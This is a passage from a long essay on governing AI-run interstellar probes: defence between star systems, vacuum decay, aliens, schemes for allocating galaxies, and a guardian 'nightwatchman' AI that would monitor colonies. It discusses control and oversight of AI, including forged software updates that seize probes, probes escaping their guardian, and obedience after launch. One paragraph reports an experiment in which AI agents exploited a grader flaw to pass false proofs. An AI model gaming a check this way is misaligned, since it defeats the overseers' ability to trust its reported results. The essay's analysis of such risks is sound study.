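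The invaders also have to carry fuel to stop. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion probe must weigh about 15 tonnes at launch to deliver 30 grams of machinery, while the defender can make the same amount from the nearest asteroid. The probe's braking rocket would also be hard to hide.

Bombardment requires no braking, and the attacker would have plenty of energy for it. A one-kilogram projectile at 99 per cent of light speed strikes with the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT. At the efficiencies Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a full swarm could launch more than 100 million of them every second. Aiming them is the difficulty, as Finnveden points out in a comment on Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), an essay about disasters that could end a galactic civilisation. An attacker must concentrate its energy on a very small area to destroy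 something far away, and the defender can move its equipment unpredictably. At 10 light-years, the attacker sees the target as it was 10 years earlier, and the weapon takes at least 10 more years to arrive. In those 20 years, a steady acceleration of a billionth of Earth's gravity would move a collector nearly 2 million kilometres.

An attacker could flood the whole swarm with light instead of aiming at individual collectors. If it turned the entire output of an identical star into a beam just wide enough to cover the swarm, the beam would add four times the light each collector normally receives, as if the collector had moved to a little less than half its distance from its own star. Designers could build collectors to survive that much light.

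The ocean that the probe is supposed to protect, however, would be much harder to defend than the swarm, because a moon cannot be moved out of the way of an attack. A rival could threaten the ocean to extract concessions.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković also expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supply and the concentration of forces. Desperate defenders could destroy everything of value except the star itself, so plunder would not be worthwhile. Attackers would also have easier options, because about a billion stars would still be undefended even if settlers had claimed 99 per cent of those in the Galaxy.

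This last argument fails once there are no unclaimed stars left. Ćirković replies that expansionists could then go to other galaxies in the Local Group, but those would fill up too. Unclaimed stars might prevent conflict while settlement continues, but to hold their claims for ever, settlers would need defences that work.

### What could favour attackers

The calculations above assume one attacking star and one defending star. If a hundred stars attacked together, their combined beams would deliver 400 times normal sunlight, enough to melt aluminium collectors. An owner safe from any single neighbour could still lose to an alliance, unless distance and mistrust kept the allies from coordinating.

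Stone expects attackers to win in the long run even without allies, and admits that this is a minority view. Stone's main example is vacuum decay, a runaway change in the laws of physics that no defence could stop. Another is a self-replicating weapon that studies a target's defences and redesigns itself to overcome them. Defenders could redesign their defences too, but Stone argues that destroying has always been easier than building, since nuclear weapons could wipe out within an hour a country that took centuries to develop. This is a good argument that attackers could destroy a system, but to conquer it they would also have to occupy it afterwards and keep out rivals. Finnveden puts the chance that space warfare favours attackers below 50 per cent, without much confidence, and Ćirković notes that nobody has made a serious strategic study of the subject.

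Messages may be a greater danger than fleets or beams. Ćirković expects violent ideologies to spread between stars by radio or self-copying software, because this is much easier than sending an army, but he also expects resistance to them to improve. In *AGI and Lock-in*, written for Forethought, Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could protect itself. A probe that listens for updates from home could be attacked this way. A forged update would arrive at the speed of light, without warning, and would give the attacker the star system undamaged. If all the probes in a fleet ran the same software, an attacker might capture every star they held with one successful forgery.

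### A secure owner can change its mind

Even perfect defences would only settle who holds each star. Suppose nobody ever loses a system, but each owner's values change on average once every 10 million years. After a billion years, the same owners could still hold the same stars, but almost none would have kept their original values.

Security could make such changes more or less likely. An owner with no enemies could spend a million years on moral reflection, and would suffer no penalty if its values drifted. MacAskill notes that even a world dictator might give up power or think again, but considers extensive reflection less likely under a dictator, who need never hear an opposing view. The same may be true of an AI alone at a star. Even if MacAskill is right about territory, values would be locked in only if owners also preserved their goals, by the methods Finnveden and colleagues describe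 or by others.

Strong defences would also protect owners whose values had gone badly wrong. Aviel Parrack, another commenter on Stone's essay, imagines a civilisation that tortures its inhabitants. Outsiders might agree that this justified a war, but they could not stop it if star systems are easy to defend.

### Mistrust and war

Other writers expect independent settlements to fight. In a 2018 paper on space colonization and suffering, the philosopher Torres argued that people who settle different worlds would evolve into different species, with their own cultures, politics and religions. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people without a common ruler live in constant fear of attack, and Torres expects the same of civilisations in space. They would be at war or would "wallow in perpetual anxiety" (quoted in Ćirković). With so many independent societies, some would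 probably also run simulations full of suffering minds.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space increases the risk of catastrophe. As Stone recalls the argument, the point of no return would come as early as a self-sustaining colony on Mars, because the colony's culture would diverge from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control the colony.

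Ćirković replies that natural selection produced aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin, and that minds that no longer reproduce biologically would leave these traits behind. This is the weaker part of the reply, because Hanson's frontier model shows how selection could continue among machines, and two AIs with incompatible goals would have reason to fight even if neither was aggressive by temperament. Ćirković accepts that goals and ideologies can cause conflict but says that Torres has to show they would usually lead to war.

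The better reply is that distance would isolate settlements less than Torres claims. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, and Ćirković compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Only delays of millennia or more would produce some of the isolation that Torres attributes to all space settlement. Distance also makes attack harder. If the defender's advantage is as large as Ćirković thinks, a civilisation that distrusts its neighbours has little to gain from striking first and can build better defences instead. If a surprise attack usually succeeds, Torres is right that even peaceful civilisations would have reason to fear each other. So the dispute, like MacAskill's argument, depends largely on the unsettled question of whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

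Ćirković also objects on moral grounds. People on Earth will probably grow more diverse as well, and they live within easy reach of each other's weapons, so Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing diversity here too. Ćirković thinks attempts to impose uniformity caused the worst atrocities in history.

### A disaster that starts at one star

Stone argues that settling many stars protects a civilisation from local disasters but also creates more places where someone could start a disaster that spreads to all of them. This argument does not depend on anyone wanting territory. Such a disaster might be accidental, but if someone started it deliberately, Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end suffering on an enormous scale.

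In the comments, Ord gives a simple model of the trade-off. Suppose that in each century every settled planet has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. As long as any planet survives, its people can resettle the others. The table extends Ord's example to more planets.

| Settled planets | Chance that all destroy themselves in the same century | Chance that one destroys everyone | Total risk per century |
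|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63% | 63% |
| 100 billion | practically zero | practically 100% | practically 100% |

With these numbers, a civilisation is safest with six planets. Keeping the total risk at 1 per cent per century across 100 billion settled star systems would require each system to keep its own risk to one in 10 trillion. Even then, the civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk. For example, if the total risk started at 1 per cent per century and halved every century, the combined risk over all time would never exceed 2 per cent.

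The arithmetic matters only if such disasters are possible. Ćirković dismisses galaxy-destroying weapons because tearing apart all the Milky Way's stars would take 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. But a weapon would not need to supply that energy if it could set off a self-sustaining process.

The main candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may be metastable (a "false vacuum"), meaning that it is not in its lowest possible energy state. If a small region dropped to a lower state, a bubble of altered physics would expand at practically the speed of light and destroy all the matter in its path. It would arrive without warning, and no defence could stop it.

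Respondents to the expert survey *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) gave an average probability of 45.6 per cent that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an average of 18.8 per cent that arbitrarily advanced technology could make it decay. Multiplying these averages gives about 9 per cent, though respondents disagreed widely on both questions. In *Destroying the universe*, Damon Binder is about 90 per cent confident that we live in a false vacuum and estimates a chance of around 25 per cent that someone could trigger its decay, combining a 10 per cent chance through the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, with a 16 per cent chance through instabilities in quantum gravity. Binder concludes that a completely laissez-faire approach to settling space would be unwise.

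Stone uses 50 per cent, reasoning that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden answers that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could ever build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. A lower-energy vacuum could likewise exist without anyone being able to reach it.

Vacuum decay is one of ten threats on Stone's list. The others include self-replicating weapons, hostile superintelligence, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone estimates the chance that each threat is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation. If the estimates were independent, the chance that at least one threat is possible and would end a galactic civilisation would be 99.6 per cent.

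Most of that total depends on contested assumptions. Self-replicating weapons, hostile superintelligence and hostile aliens threaten every star only if attackers have the advantage. Finnveden adds that the collapse of one society, also on the list, would not automatically spread to the rest. Without these four risks, the total falls to 71 per cent. Stone assigns probabilities of 10 or 20 per cent to the more speculative physics, such as time travel and changes to the constants of nature, but says a conservative figure would be nearer 1 per cent. Using 1 per cent for those and Binder's figure for vacuum decay lowers the total to 28 per cent, nearly all of it from vacuum decay.

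A commenter, Michael St Jules, finds a flaw in the step from "possible" to "inevitable". Stone treats the risk in each star system in each century as independent, but all these risks depend on the same unknown facts. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, a hundred billion civilisations could try for a billion years without any risk. On Binder's figures, there is a 75 per cent chance that nobody can, so adding civilisations could raise the risk towards 25 per cent but never beyond it. Stone replies that a civilisation would need to know that its risk was zero, and could not tell a coin that always lands heads from one that lands tails once in a billion throws.

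There may also be far fewer people able to cause such a disaster than settled stars. Binder considers it very unlikely that the resources of one solar system would be enough in the near term, and the surveyed experts generally expected that even a civilisation with a galaxy's resources would face serious difficulties. In a poll attached to the essay, Stone explained that the "probably" in its title meant just over 50 per cent.

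This leaves a serious risk, though not a near-certain one, and it is an unexpected argument for designers to give all their probes the same values. Another commenter, OscarD, notes that the cumulative odds hold only if star systems behave independently. If every star had a copy of the same AI, and that AI firmly refused to experiment on the vacuum, a deliberate experiment would be little more likely across a hundred billion stars than at one. Accidents would still be possible, as Ord points out, and so would a mistake about physics that all the copies shared.

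### Does dominance hold star by star?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could survive for millions of years, assuming it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AIs that far outnumber people and disloyal AIs, and in the extreme case assign one to watch each of them. They suspect that much less would be enough, and that the institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from leaving for parts of space it does not govern. Departures would probably stop mattering once it had claimed all the accessible resources in space.

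The first probe to reach an uninhabited star system meets the assumption better than any government on Earth could, because it has no population to watch and every machine in the system belongs to it. It would keep this position as long as it inspected its successors and supervised any society it created.

But a probe's dominance ends at the edge of its system. A neighbour 10 light-years away has similar resources, and the probe sees what the neighbour was doing 10 years ago. It can't stop the neighbour from building weapons or launching ships. Without a single dominant institution, a galaxy of locally dominant probes would be stable only if defence were so strong that no probe could seriously harm another. Vacuum decay would defeat this arrangement, because if it started anywhere in the Galaxy, it would reach every star within about 100,000 years.

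If a single group controlled all the launches, most neighbours would be allies, and the danger would come from the occasional probe whose values had drifted. A hundred allied stars might be able to overpower it, as in the example of the combined beams. But the stronger each star's defences are, the harder it is to remove a drifted probe, because designers can't easily give strong defences only to the probes that will keep their values.

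### Aliens

A government that controlled every launch from Earth could prevent human rivals but not alien ones. Finnveden and colleagues treat aliens as the main exception to their argument, because an alien civilisation could already be stronger than ours when the two met. For a well-prepared fleet, meeting a stronger alien civilisation is the most likely way for an outside force to end lock-in.

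In 2021 Robin Hanson and colleagues proposed a model of "grabby" aliens, which expand quickly and prevent new civilisations from arising in the space they take. The model assumes that evolution must pass through several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce intelligence. If so, most civilisations should appear much later in cosmic history than ours, on planets of long-lived stars. Grabby aliens would explain why we are early, because they would soon fill the space where later civilisations could otherwise evolve. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, points out that other scientists have forcefully challenged the hard-steps premise, and uses a model without it.

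In Kipping's model, every galaxy has the same small chance per year of starting a wave of probes, and every wave spreads at a constant speed. The share of galaxies that the waves have filled by now is

f = 1 − e^(−X),

where X is the average number of waves that would have reached a given galaxy. X rises in proportion to the launch rate and to the cube of the speed. Kipping's figure of one launch per 240,000 galaxies, at a tenth of light speed, assumes that the first launches came 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. If they were possible after 4.5 billion years, one per million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now, or one per billion at almost the speed of light. Since f is 50 per cent when X is 0.69 and 99.9 per cent when X is 6.9, a launch rate only ten times higher turns a half-full universe into an almost completely full one.

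Kipping assumes that observers like us can arise only where no wave has arrived. We would then find our own galaxy empty whether or not anyone had launched a wave, so its emptiness doesn't show that nobody has. The self-indication assumption, a disputed principle for reasoning about our own existence, favours universes with more observers in our position. More launches imply more civilisations but leave fewer empty galaxies for new ones. Kipping calculates that the number of observers is greatest when X is 1 and waves have filled 63 per cent of the universe. Under a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, we can infer little from our existence about how full the universe is.

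Even in the crowded universe, with X at 1 and the first launches 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, Kipping's formula puts the chance of a wave reaching a still-empty galaxy at about 0.03 per cent over the next million years and roughly one in four over the next billion. This agrees fairly well with Finnveden and colleagues, who expect billions of years to pass before we first see another civilisation. Their estimate comes from an extension of Hanson's model, which relies on hard steps, whereas Kipping's formula supports it without them. Lock-in therefore looks fairly safe from aliens for a few million years, but not for many billions.

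The outcome of contact with aliens would again depend on the balance between attack and defence. If both sides could hold their territory, a border would form and each side's values would remain locked in within its own territory. Ćirković excludes contact with aliens from his claim that defenders have the advantage, because one side might have far better technology. That gap would close if both had reached technological maturity. But Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that values would stay stable in a civilisation that gives up new technology and most learning. Probes that did this before reaching maturity would have the most reliable values but would be least able to resist aliens that had kept developing technology.

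Staying at home would not avoid the problem, because the stars that one group of designers declines to claim may end up under values that no human chose. Ćirković points out that if humanity refused to settle space, it would leave space to other species, and Earth would be an easy target if Torres is right about interstellar war. MacAskill estimates that if all life on Earth died out, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

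## Proposals on timing and shares: who may launch, when and for how much

If star systems are easy to defend, the first owner of a star may keep it permanently. Rules about who may launch would then matter more than any later law, and so far hardly any such rules exist.

### What present law settles

The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose members include the United States, Russia and China. Under Article II, outer space and the bodies in it are "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use or any other means. The article sets no distance limit, so it covers a planet in the Andromeda galaxy as well as the Moon. Article VI makes each state responsible for its private missions, which it must authorise and keep under "continuing supervision".

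Light lag would prevent a state from supervising an AI-run probe as Article VI requires. On a strict reading, no state could lawfully let a company launch such a probe. A government might reply that it had supervised the design, or that onboard software supervises the probe. No court has ruled on the question.

Article II also has a gap. The United States (2015), Luxembourg (2017), the United Arab Emirates (2019) and Japan (2021) have passed laws that let companies own the material they extract in space. Owning ore is different from owning the ground it came from, and the American law disclaims any sovereignty over celestial bodies. But a company that used machines to turn half of Mercury into solar collectors, as Armstrong and Sandberg describe, could own most of what made the planet valuable without claiming the planet. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would put such resources under an international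 regime, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and it applies only within the solar system.

No treaty has rules on interstellar launches or the goals of autonomous probes, and the five American craft now leaving the solar system needed no international permission. According to CEPA's *AI Space Race Regulations Required*, the European Union's AI Act does not address AI in space, and the United States and China have no legal framework for it either. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) recommends international rules, but its recommendations are not binding. Any state can also leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice, well before a probe could reach even the nearest star, which is more than four light-years away.

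New rules may be slow to arrive. Sandler (2025) points out in *Governing Outer Space* that activity in orbit is already outpacing the law, and that cooperation between states has declined since the first space race. Technology could advance much faster than the rules. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that AI might compress a century of economic growth into a decade, so anyone who thought we might settle space this century should allow for the possibility that we do so within twenty years.

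### The case for waiting

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should make itself safe from catastrophe and then deliberate about its values, in a "long reflection", before it does anything irreversible. Once a probe has launched, designers who change their minds can no longer simply rewrite its goals and must depend on its willingness to obey. Forethought adds a practical reason to wait until we are close to technological maturity, since only then will we know which dangers, such as vacuum decay, the rules have to guard against.

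Ord estimates that each year of delay puts only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach. A debate lasting 10,000 years would lose two parts in a million, and the loss would reach 1 per cent only after about 50 million years. Stars also burn fuel while nobody uses their light, but a star like the Sun loses only about a ten-billionth of its lifetime each year. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), calculating that from a utilitarian point of view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

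These calculations treat all galaxies alike and ignore impatience. Someone who expects to die of old age before the debate ends, or who wants a particular star rather than a share of the total, has good reason to leave early. They also assume that the debate improves the plan. A reader of one plan for the future asked whether a long reflection would really be a "long memetic war", in which rival groups used the time to convert each other.

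Enforcing the delay would be harder than accepting the losses it would cause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander discusses a proposal for the United States and China to slow down AI together and explains why such a deal could not last for many decades. Arms treaties collapse. For example, Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Some parties may cheat in secret. Technology also gets cheaper, until so many people can do what the deal forbids that nobody can monitor them all.

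A ban on launches would be easier to police at first, because launching takes so much energy. Sending off one 15-tonne fusion probe at 80 per cent of light speed would require about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules if half of the energy reached the probe. That is roughly three years of the world's present energy use, too much to hide. But in the proposal Alexander discusses, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s. If energy use grew as much, one launch would take about five days' worth. A finished swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would gather enough in less than a thousandth of a second, so by then the ban would have to restrain whoever controlled the swarm.

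Cheats might gain less than they hoped. If someone breaks the ban with a probe at 80 per cent of light speed, and the others launch probes at 99 per cent ten years later, the faster probes overtake it about 42 light-years out. The cheat then gets first to only the nearest thousand or so stars. This deters cheating only if the law-abiding parties keep faster probes ready to launch, which would also make it easy for them to cheat.

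### The scheme in *AI 2040*

Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Delegates then negotiate a treaty on the cosmos with the help of superintelligent advisers. The details are in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander reports that the team kept them out of the main text because it worried that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

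The epilogue describes a scheme in which people in general receive claims on cosmic resources and may sell them. Dividing the about 20 billion reachable galaxies equally among 8 billion people would give each person two and a half. The epilogue also mentions setting aside a tenth for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, but describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources in stages: 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on.

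The supplement argues for agreeing on shares early because doing so would affect how people behave before any probe leaves. If people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will compete for advantage as superintelligence arrives, when they should be cooperating to make it safe.

The staged release would let some galaxies move out of reach, and how many depends on how long the stages become. If the intervals kept growing tenfold, the tenth and last share would come after 10 billion years, when 80 per cent of today's reachable galaxies would be out of range. If every share lost galaxies at Ord's average rate, the schedule would lose about a tenth of the total, nearly all of it from the last two shares. Releasing the farthest galaxies first would avoid almost all of this loss, because the nearest ones stay in reach longest. But the farthest galaxies are also the ones where nobody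 could ever correct a mistake.

Bans on torture and slavery would apply to every owner. According to the supplement, finding their exact limits "might take non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). That would involve knowing, for instance, which experiences count as negative and whether a painful one is acceptable if a very good life requires it. The AI at the icy moon has the same difficulty defining "alive", and in both cases a mistaken definition would apply everywhere at once.

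A reader in the *AI 2040* discussion asked why superintelligences able to settle these questions would not also settle the rest of moral philosophy before the delegates signed anything. A team member replied that they might, and that it would be right to use them for this. The team had described particular rules only to make the scenario concrete. The team member also conceded that AIs good at philosophy may not come about by default, and that the team should have thought about this more. If the AIs advising the delegates were poor philosophers, a treaty that relied on them could make their errors permanent.

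### When people can sell their galaxies

Nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies are too far away for an owner on Earth ever to receive material, or even a report, from them. Owning one of these galaxies would therefore amount to having the right to choose the goals of the first probe sent there, and selling the claim would mean selling that right.

The main objection to the scheme is that free sale of shares would let those who are rich in one decade buy permanent control. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the country's industry.

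How far this would go depends on the price. Suppose the reachable galaxies were worth as much in total as everything people own on Earth, roughly $500 trillion. A galaxy would then cost $25,000, and a fortune of $500 billion would buy one galaxy in a thousand. But many people might care little about places they can never visit, and so sell for much less. At $250 a galaxy, the same fortune would buy a tenth of the reachable universe.

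Another commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that such a sell-off could happen, because giving everybody a share of the cosmos would create so much new wealth that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The commenter adds that some owners would have their own plans, such as being worshipped by whatever life arose there. The argument about money works if a galaxy sells for $25,000, since the buyers would need all the assets in the world, but not if it sells for $250, when they would need only 1 per cent. A sale at that lower price might not last, because a later government could declare it unfair and reverse it, at least for galaxies that the buyers' probes had not yet reached and fortified.

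The objectors also dispute that poverty would be harmless in a rich future. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If energy ultimately limits how long a mind can run, the owner of one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand. The supplement's own point about jockeying also applies here, since people who expect to keep whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives have a strong reason to grab more beforehand and to resist safety measures that might slow them down. Setting aside a tenth for altruists would probably not change this, because people could learn to look altruistic.

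### Shares that nobody can sell, and shells that nobody owns yet

Concentration would be much harder if the shares were inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Many legal systems already forbid people to sell their organs or themselves into slavery. Such a rule would block some trades that both sides want. Its defenders expect nearly everyone to find a use for a share, if only by mining it and sending the proceeds home, though proceeds could be sent home only from the nearest tenth of the galaxies.

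The rule would also have to cover the probe's instructions. Otherwise, a buyer could pay an owner to load a particular set of goals while the owner kept the title, which for most galaxies would amount to a sale. Preventing this would mean checking why owners chose their probes' goals.

The critics also propose leaving most of space unallocated at first. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, and some later contest or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years. The first shell contains only about one in 10,000 of the Galaxy's stars, so early mistakes would be small, and each round could correct the faults of the one before.

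Dividing space into shells of equal thickness works better for the Galaxy than for the universe. Probes travelling at nearly the speed of light would cross a shell in about 1,000 years, so the process would have to produce a decision every millennium to stay ahead of them. Reaching the far side of the Milky Way would take about 75 rounds. The next 2,400 shells, out to Andromeda, hold little except dwarf galaxies, and the edge of the reachable universe is 16.5 million rounds away. A probe flying straight to a distant galaxy couldn't be held back until its shell's round, because expansion might carry the galaxy out of reach first.

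Designers could get around this by sending probes without an owner and naming the owner in a later message. If a probe flew at 99 per cent of light speed to a galaxy a billion light-years away, the designers would have about 10 million years to decide. This would avoid most of the loss from a long reflection, but only if the probes still accepted an owner they had no record of and nobody could forge the message.

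Any scheme that distributes shares in rounds also has to decide who counts. If each later round gives every person an equal share, people who copy themselves get more. If an uploaded mind and all its copies each made one copy a year, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 years. Counting all copies of a mind as one person would prevent the crudest version of this, but it would not stop someone from raising many similar minds. A ban on shaping one's offspring would raise hard questions about the offspring's rights. Without a good rule, the later rounds would reward fast reproduction, the same trait that wins on Hanson's frontier.

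### Would anyone respect the claims?

Simon Lermen thinks the whole discussion rests on a failure of imagination. In *On Owning Galaxies*, he ridicules the expectation that shares in an AI company will soon buy moons and galaxies, and the worry that most people will become an underclass owning "mere continents or major planets". He argues that property rights would not survive if AI killed or disempowered everyone.

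*Dos Capital* raises doubts that apply even if people stay in charge. Property rights have not been secure over long periods on Earth, so there is little reason to expect them to last indefinitely across galaxies. The essay it criticises assumes that they will, yet also calls for aggressive taxes on wealth, which are themselves a failure to respect property. And if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up with nearly all of it.

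A reply to *On Owning Galaxies* gives the best reason to think that claims might carry over. It argues that companies will probably keep training their AIs to serve users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, as they would instruct a good remote worker. There may be little time to change this before the AIs become superintelligent. Governments would then ask obedient superintelligences how to reach the far future safely, and existing law would survive because nobody had replaced it.

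LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) uses history to defend property rights and liberal institutions. Marx saw real dangers in early industrial society, including falling wages and the concentration of capital, and concluded that only a radical break could avert them. Instead, wages rose, inequality fell and political power spread. LawAI credits these changes to the same institutions that had made industry possible. The comparison is weaker for a world run by AI. Nineteenth-century employers needed workers, who could strike, and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers. If machines do the work and the fighting, people with few assets may have nothing to bargain with, and the rich could change the law in their own favour.

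Courts and police protect property on Earth, but they cannot reach another galaxy in time to help. A claim there can be worth something only if the machines there uphold it. To preserve property rights in space, designers would therefore have to include them among every probe's goals, much as they would with any other value.

### "Keep me faithful"

Equal shares would give people of every creed part of the universe. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader objected that large parts would go to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics, and that bans on torture and slavery were far from enough to prevent great losses there. Another commenter replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas over the whole future. People used to fight over religion constantly, the commenter argued, and agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than most other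 arrangements. The commenter also thought settlers were unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years.

Wei Dai, the cryptographer who devised updateless decision theory, then asked what would stop believers from competing to show their loyalty by telling obedient AIs to "keep me faithful" to their creed. The commenter replied that only a few would do it, because it takes an odd combination of strategic thinking about AI and a desire that one's orthodoxy never develop, and that even those few would probably find their way to something good and beautiful over a billion years. Dai thought it required no strategy, because once an AI assistant can do the job competently, someone among billions of believers will ask it to, and the practice will spread by imitation, as the threat of hell for unbelievers did. The reader who had raised the objection agreed with Dai and expected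 this kind of lock-in to be normal, since many fundamentalists learn never to put themselves in a position to question their faith.

Dai's side has the stronger argument. The estimate of a few thousand years is based on a past in which every believer died and had to teach a successor, whereas an archived AI could preserve the original creed unchanged. Irreversible commitments also accumulate. If one uncommitted community in a thousand made such a request each century and none ever went back, half would be locked in after about 70,000 years and 99.9 per cent after 700,000. The share would level off only if some communities were never inclined to make the request, or if a rule prevented it.

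The commenter suggested one such rule, that nobody may make a permanent commitment without some awareness of what they are giving up. Others would rather aim at coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Some people object that the selves they would become after 1,000 years of thought might be alien to them. One answer is to ask what those later selves would do if they were trying to help the present person, and to act only where many simulated versions agree. A believer might refuse all of this, because the request to the AI was meant to stop a wiser self from persuading them.

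### How each rule shapes the outcome

The allocation rules differ in who gets to choose the probes' goals, and so in which of the four long-run outcomes they favour.

| Rule | Who chooses the goals | Likeliest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Whoever launches soonest and fastest | Competition, or uniformity if one group has a long lead |
| Auction | The richest bidders | A patchwork of a few huge regions |
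| Equal shares that people can sell | Everyone at first, then the buyers | A patchwork whose regions grow larger |
| Equal shares that nobody can sell | Everyone | A patchwork of billions of small regions |
| Staged release | Early owners, then whoever the later rounds favour | Governed change if the reserve is safe, otherwise competition |

First-come claims are the worst choice for designers who want their probes to do more than spread, because any year spent on reflection or restraint can mean losing stars to someone else. Such claims could still produce uniformity, because a group that controlled the only swarm around the Sun could claim everything before anyone else launched.

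An auction ends the race through space, though bidders may compete to build up money beforehand. If the organisers divided the proceeds equally among everyone, the result would resemble equal shares that people can sell. The same rich buyers would end up with most of the galaxies, and everyone else would have cash. That cash could pay for many good things on Earth, but the people who received it would have no say over what the probes do.

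Inalienable shares give as many people as possible a say, but they also create the most owners who could do something terrible. If one person in a million wanted to fill a galaxy with suffering or experiment with the vacuum, there would be 8,000 such people. Equal shares therefore need universal bans more than the other allocation rules do. If those bans were effective, the patchwork would partly become a case of governed change, because people could keep whatever values they liked in their own regions, within limits that applied to everyone.

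Staged release is the only one of these rules designed to leave the main decision open, but it also depends most on enforcement. The owners of the first tenth of the universe would have self-replicating probes and the resources of billions of galaxies, and fewer than four doublings of their territory would give them the rest. Keeping the other nine-tenths free would require stopping unauthorised launches from every star they had already settled.

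## Proposals for enforcement on board: a guardian AI in every probe

Any rule about who may settle which stars needs an enforcer at each star. In an article published on 26 August 2026, Forethought proposed giving this task to a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence on every departing probe. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, credits the article to Mia Taylor alone. The name "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens.

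### Punishment comes too late

If an aggressor conquers a settled galaxy, the neighbours may not find out for millions of years. Each of them would rather strengthen its own defences and leave punishment, which would take a lot of resources, to others. If defenders have the advantage over attackers, any attempt to punish the aggressor might also fail.

Forethought wants to prevent three kinds of harm: races that waste resources, disasters that spread from one star to all others, and suffering on an astronomical scale. Triggering vacuum decay is the extreme case. Inhabitants of other star systems would get no warning before it killed them, so someone has to prevent it at the star where it would begin.

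A small experiment illustrates how quickly AI agents can start breaking a rule that is not promptly enforced. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that Google DeepMind set 100 agents running the same AI model to work on 71 mathematical problems and told them that cheating would earn no credit. After about an hour, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within another 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Some agents joined in because they had seen false proofs pass and concluded that the threat was a bluff. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and tried to stop the others, but nobody was reading their complaints and they could not remove false proofs. This was a single run of less than an hour and a half, so it is weak evidence about colonies. But the protesters lacked the power to stop a violation on the spot, which Forethought would give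 a nightwatchman.

Forethought took the idea from the space supplement to *AI 2040*, where the AI Futures Project mentions it in passing as a way to stop colonies from seizing other people's stars. Forethought also credits Avi Parrack, one of its former researchers, who had commented on Stone's essay about galactic disasters. Parrack imagined powerful guardians that would escort settlers to their new star and check that what they built there met the rules. The guardians could be provably safe AIs, simpler automatic mechanisms or both. Another commenter had suggested sending AI monitors with settlers. According to Forethought, people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had been thinking along these lines for years.

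### What the nightwatchman does

A nightwatchman would arrive with the probe, when nothing in the star system could resist it. To keep its superiority as the colony grew, it would have to monitor the build-up of industry and every new superintelligence. Each superintelligence would have to either share the nightwatchman's goals or be unable to interfere with it. The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusts, would also audit how the colony uses its computers and other resources.

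Every probe leaving the system would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, and no probe could break any limits the rules set on racing. Enforcement would therefore spread as fast as settlement. But if one colony escaped its nightwatchman, the probes it sent out would not need to carry one.

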